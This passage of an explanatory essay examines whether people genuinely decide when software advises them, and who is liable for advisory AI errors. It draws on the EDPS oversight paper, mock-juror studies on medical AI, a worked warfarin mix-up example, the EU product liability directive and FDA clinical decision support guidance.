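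The rule on input would not have helped OQ much. Data can be representative of borrowers in general and still contain a false entry about one of them. The GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A bank that buys a score also controls only what it sends to the agency, not the agency's files. If the agency runs the software and the bank receives only a number, it is debatable whether the bank is the deployer.

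Monitoring has a similar weakness. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it refuses a group of reliable applicants because their scores are too low, it cannot detect the mistake from its records. The bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay, though it would have to accept some losses.

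### How to tell whether a person really decides

The GDPR and the AI Act both depend on the difference between a person who decides and one who merely approves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines this difference in practice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper does not offer a legal interpretation, but it recommends that organisations presume a process is automated and apply effective oversight where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

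The paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The AI Act covers the first three much better than the last:

| Condition | Closest duty in the AI Act | A failure the EDPS describes |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has the means to override the system | Article 14, on makers | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| The reviewer has the information to judge the output | Article 14, on makers | Advisers in Polish job centres could not easily tell whether the software had classified a jobseeker correctly |
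| The reviewer has real authority to disagree | Article 26, on users | Some managers in those job centres discouraged or banned changes |
| The reviewer's aims fit the task | No explicit duty | Australian welfare staff had targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy |

NaviHealth's length-of-stay goal is another example of the last failure. A loan officer may face a milder form of the same pressure. If the officer overrides a low score and the borrower defaults, the officer has to explain the loss, but nobody hears about a refused applicant who would have repaid. The EDPS cites an experiment on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead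 of fairness.

The paper recommends regular outside audits of how much people depend on the system. It mentions VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, because an audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS is right to treat this figure as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of blind trust. As with the two banks, the figure could mean that officers almost always defer to the software or that they would have reached most of the same conclusions without it.

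Auditors can learn more if reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, as the health workers in Nigeria did. The EDPS suggests considering this, and adds that a second reviewer can be more useful if the two judge separately. Both methods take staff time, and a lender that bought a score to speed up its decisions may not want to pay for them on every application. It could use them on a random sample and on cases close to the cut-off.

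Organisations can also test reviewers directly. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A bank could mix invented applications, in which the payslips plainly contradict the score, with real ones. If officers followed the score on most of the invented applications, the bank would have good evidence that its lending decisions were automated in practice, even though a person signed each one.

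## Who is liable when someone acts on a system's advice

How European law treats a credit score depends on whether a person really made the decision. When a decision injures somebody, courts must also decide whether the person who made it took reasonable care, and whether the maker of the software or the organisation that installed it should pay too.

Most research on this concerns doctors. The Medical Protection Society, which represents British doctors accused of medical errors, gives the example of software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. According to Polish Express, the society warns that the patient could end up in intensive care with severe bleeding and that the doctor could end up in court.

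The following details of the example are invented. A blood test called the INR measures how slowly the patient's blood clots. The result should be between 2 and 3, because a lower value means a risk of clots and a higher one a risk of bleeding. The hospital record shows 1.5, so the software recommends a higher dose. But the laboratory has filed another patient's result by mistake, and this patient's true value is 4. The doctor raises the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

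### Four combinations under the negligence standard

In the US and Germany, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling short of what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Some courts instead compare the doctor's conduct with what most doctors customarily do.

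A court considers the software's advice among the circumstances when judging a doctor's conduct, but following that advice is not a complete defence. The court judges the doctor on what they could have known at the time, so whether the advice was right does not decide the case on its own.

| | The advice was wrong | The advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | The doctor raises the dose because of the misfiled result. This is negligent if a careful doctor would have noticed a warning sign, such as fresh bruises. | The doctor gives the correct dose and the patient bleeds anyway. This is usually not negligent, because warfarin can cause bleeding even at the correct dose. |
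| The doctor overrode it | The doctor doubts the result, leaves the dose alone and orders a repeat test, but the patient bleeds before it comes back. This is probably not negligent, unless the signs called for faster action. | The record correctly shows 4 and the software recommends a lower dose, but the doctor raises it. This is negligent unless the doctor had a sound reason. |

A doctor who overrides the software needs to be able to show their reason later. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, an article for South African doctors, says insurers expect doctors to note at the time why they agreed or disagreed with the software.

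### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

Legal scholars once feared that negligence law would discourage doctors from using AI. The law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed a recommendation for an unusual treatment would take a legal risk. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks for inclusion.

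Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In the story, software advised her doctor to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

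In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint their own medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Software recommended | Doctor gave | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
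|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

The doctor in the bottom row went against both the software and standard care, so the low score reflects both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the software. In the 2020 survey, Americans rated a decision 1.22 points higher if the software had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points. The German results are less consistent, but no group rated doctors clearly lower for following the software. Fear of lawsuits therefore seems to give doctors a reason to follow AI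 advice, the opposite of what the scholars expected.

The treatment the doctor chose always did harm, so the advice was bad whenever the doctor followed it and good whenever the doctor overrode it. This means American participants were more forgiving of doctors who accepted bad advice than of doctors who rejected good advice. The experiments did not test doctors who accepted good advice or rejected bad advice. They also used a single short story, without the rival expert witnesses that an American jury would hear.

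### A missed brain bleed

In one study, people were more likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with software that turned out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits, including one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

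The radiologist made the same mistake each time. A jury may reasonably treat a correct warning from the software as evidence that the bleed was visible, but this evidence is weaker if the software often raises false alarms. If nine in ten of its warnings are false, a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI makes no mistakes and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it does.

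The radiologist's workflow also matters. In a later experiment with the same case, 282 people read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had found no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The lower figure is close to the one for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study. The experiment does not establish whether participants valued the independent first reading or just the extra look.

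Reading every scan twice takes time, and most radiologists will not do it just to protect themselves in court. Agreeing with the software is a quicker way to avoid the penalty. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. In experiments, doctors already miss many of a system's errors, and this incentive could make them reluctant to act on the ones they notice.

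### What the maker and the hospital may owe

The injured warfarin patient could also sue the software's maker. Product liability law in the United States covers unsafe designs and inadequate warnings, but courts there have often been reluctant to treat software as a product.

If a court does, the maker may invoke the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. Under this doctrine, a maker that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter. The maker of the warfarin software could argue that its manual told doctors to confirm that each blood result belonged to the right patient.

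This argument works well for drugs, because a doctor who learns that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy can ask whether the patient is pregnant. But a general warning that results may be wrong does not help a doctor work out which of today's 40 results is wrong. The doctrine also covers only claims about warnings, so the patient could still argue that the design was unsafe, for example because the software did not compare the new result with earlier ones. And when a chatbot advises a patient directly, no doctor acts as the intermediary.

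The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, which here includes misfiling the result. It may also be liable for its own failures, such as installing the software badly, not training staff, or ignoring reports of earlier mix-ups.

Contracts can change who ultimately pays. In a 2009 article in *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for hospital software, which protected makers from liability even when clinicians had followed the instructions. The usual justification was that trained clinicians should catch the software's mistakes.

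Suppose a court awards the warfarin patient $1 million against the hospital, and the contract limits the maker's share to one year's fee of $50,000. The hospital has to pay the other $950,000, even if the software's design was mostly to blame. The patient can still sue the maker because the patient never signed the contract, but the hospital may have agreed, in terms the doctor has probably never read, to reimburse the maker for such claims.

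### The European directive on defective products

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against the maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless.

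Several of the directive's rules would help the warfarin patient:

- The doctor's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law.
- The maker cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient.
- If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the software was defective.
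- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can then try to prove otherwise.
- A maker that controls the software's updates can be liable for failing to provide one that safety required.

The harder issue is whether software is defective when it calculates correctly from a false entry. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable use and the other products it will connect to. A hospital's record system is one of those products, and mix-ups in it are foreseeable. The patient would have a strong argument if the INR result had been six weeks old, because software can easily check a date. The argument is weaker if the result was recent but came from the wrong patient, because the software might have no way to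 detect the error.

The directive may help users of health chatbots less, because a court can reduce the maker's liability if the injured person was partly at fault. A maker might blame a user who left out a symptom. The user could reply that such omissions are foreseeable and that the chatbot should have asked.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not a refused loan like OQ's. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification may bring them under the new ones. Member states must also write the directive into national law, and only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Ireland's government had not published a draft by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

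National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

The MPS has asked the UK government for a similar change, which would treat AI as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The society defends doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability to makers, but the Law Commission, the official law reform body, also provisionally proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. It would keep the existing defences for makers, updated for digital products, according to its *Product liability* page.

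### The American test for exempt software

Before such software reaches a hospital, its maker has to find out whether it counts as a medical device. American law exempts some advisory software from the rules for devices, which can include review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

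- It does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The warfarin software might qualify, because a single blood result counts as medical information and a routine dose change is not urgent. Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review, so a sepsis alarm would probably fail. The FDA also cites automation bias as a reason for this limit.

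The FDA issued this guidance in January 2026 to replace the 2022 version. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes the main changes. Under the old version, software was a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples of such software include several risk scores. Makers can also now describe their methods in less detail.

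Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers in this field, welcome much of this but worry that risk scores without proper validation could harm patients. The change on single recommendations is easier to defend, because in the experiment with radiologists, one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning helped more than a list of five diagnoses. The old preference for lists therefore did not clearly make patients safer.

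Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved its limit on urgent decisions from one criterion to another but kept its overall approach, and still has not defined "time-critical". The exemption from the device rules does not cover software that advises patients directly, though the FDA may choose not to enforce those rules for some of it under other policies.

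### Reviewing the reasoning and reviewing the data

A doctor can review the basis for a recommendation without discovering that the data is false. Suppose the software displays the INR of 1.5, the target of 2 to 3, and the guideline that recommends a higher dose for a low result. The doctor can confirm that 1.5 is below 2 and that the guideline applies. The reasoning is correct, but the patient gets a dangerous dose because the INR is false.

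The FDA's guidance recommends that makers state which inputs the software needs, how staff should obtain them and what quality they must have. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. But such a flag would not catch another patient's result if the value was a common one, such as 1.5.

A better display could still make the error easier to catch. If the screen showed that the patient's last five results were all between 2.4 and 2.7, a sudden 1.5 would stand out. The doctor might then ask about missed pills or order another test, though only the test would check the record against the patient's blood.

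The exemption also depends on how the maker intends doctors to use the software, so it could still apply at a busy clinic where doctors accept nearly every recommendation within seconds. The learned intermediary doctrine similarly assumes that a doctor will use professional judgement before the advice reaches the patient. If the doctor does not, the patient may lose both the protection of regulation before sale and a claim against the maker afterwards.

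### The case for leaving the main duty with the doctor

There are still good reasons to hold the doctor mainly responsible. The doctor is the last person who can stop an error before it reaches the patient, whether it began in the laboratory, the record or the software. The doctor can also obtain evidence that nobody else has. Software cannot feel a rigid abdomen or hear a slight hesitation in a patient's voice, as Bizcommunity's article points out, and its maker could not write a rule for every such sign.

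A single clear duty also discourages people from leaving the checking to one another, as they did before the strike on Minab. If doctors could escape liability by showing that the software had approved the dose, they would have little reason to examine the patient's arms for bruises. Patients also benefit, because they know who treated them, and that person has a licence to lose and usually insurance, whereas the software's maker may be a foreign company they have never heard of.

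Doctors have always relied on laboratories and colleagues, and courts judge them by whether that reliance was reasonable. A doctor who had no sign that the INR result was wrong, and no reason to repeat the test, would not be negligent. Much of the complaint that doctors take the blame for software is therefore about how juries might apply this standard, not about the standard itself.

That is a strong argument, but it justifies a duty only for errors the doctor had a fair chance to catch. A fair chance means that the doctor could have known something was wrong, had time to look into it, and had real power to refuse the advice. NaviHealth's case managers could formally disagree with a forecast, but they risked their jobs if they did so too often.

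### Who can check most cheaply

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula that helps to divide the duty. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom apply this literally to doctors, but it shows why the right person to check can vary.

Suppose one INR result in 200 belongs to the wrong patient, and one in 50 of those errors leads to a severe bleed, with a loss of $500,000. The expected loss per result is then

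1/200 × 1/50 × $500,000 = $50

Without barcodes, a $15 repeat test would be worthwhile for every patient. If barcodes costing 50 cents per sample could prevent 90% of the mix-ups, the expected loss would fall from $50 to $5, which is less than the cost of a repeat test. The hospital should therefore buy the barcodes, and it would be unfair to blame the doctor for not retesting everyone.

If the doctor notices fresh bruises that raise the chance of a wrong result to one in ten, the expected loss rises to $1,000 and the doctor should order the test. The hospital and the maker should therefore be responsible for errors they can prevent across all patients, and the doctor for acting on signs in the patient at hand.

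### Crumple zones and responsibility gaps

Blame does not always follow this division. Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. This person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", she wrote in a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, but as Chiodo and colleagues note, the human one can protect the faulty system and allow it to stay in use. If the hospital dismisses the warfarin doctor and changes nothing else, the next mix-up is just as likely.

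Philosophers have also worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because neither their makers nor their users can predict or control what they will do. The gap seems narrower for an adviser, since a person makes the final decision. But it can still exist if the doctor had no reason to doubt the advice and the maker could not have foreseen it.

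Some apparent gaps are ordinary accidents. Even a hospital with excellent barcodes will occasionally misfile a result, and nobody may have done anything wrong. The patient still needs compensation, which liability without fault, as in the European directive, can provide in some of these cases.

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that the gap in liability is smaller than it looks, because people make choices at every stage of an AI system's life. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his 2026 proposal in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For each of five layers of choices, courts would establish who decided, whether the decision caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility under existing law.

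| Layer | A choice to examine in the warfarin case |
|---|---|
| Objective | The maker rewarded the software for bringing INR results into range, but not for spotting implausible ones |
| Training | The maker used only carefully checked records |
| Deployment | The hospital connected the software without a check on patients' identity |
| Use | The doctor accepted the recommendation despite the bruises |
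| Care afterwards | Nobody acted on reports of earlier mix-ups |

Hilbert argues that a maker is still responsible for kinds of failure it knows about, even if it cannot predict each output. This is a convincing reply to Matthias in the warfarin case, since everyone involved knows that hospitals sometimes mix up results. But the five layers cover the AI system and its users, so the laboratory worker who misfiled the result does not clearly belong to any of them. An inquiry into advisory software needs to start with whoever produced the data.

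Responsibility also gets harder to divide as people and software work together more closely. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off. If a doctor and a language model discuss a dose for ten minutes, their exchange shows more about how they chose the dose, but makes it less clear whose decision it was.

Hilbert acknowledges that several companies may have shaped one system, an injured person can rarely inspect it, it may change after its release, and lawsuits take years. Because injured people have so little access, he proposes that companies should have to show they took adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs. In the warfarin case, the companies would need a record of which result the software read and what it displayed when the doctor raised the dose. A hospital that keeps only the final prescription could not supply that record.
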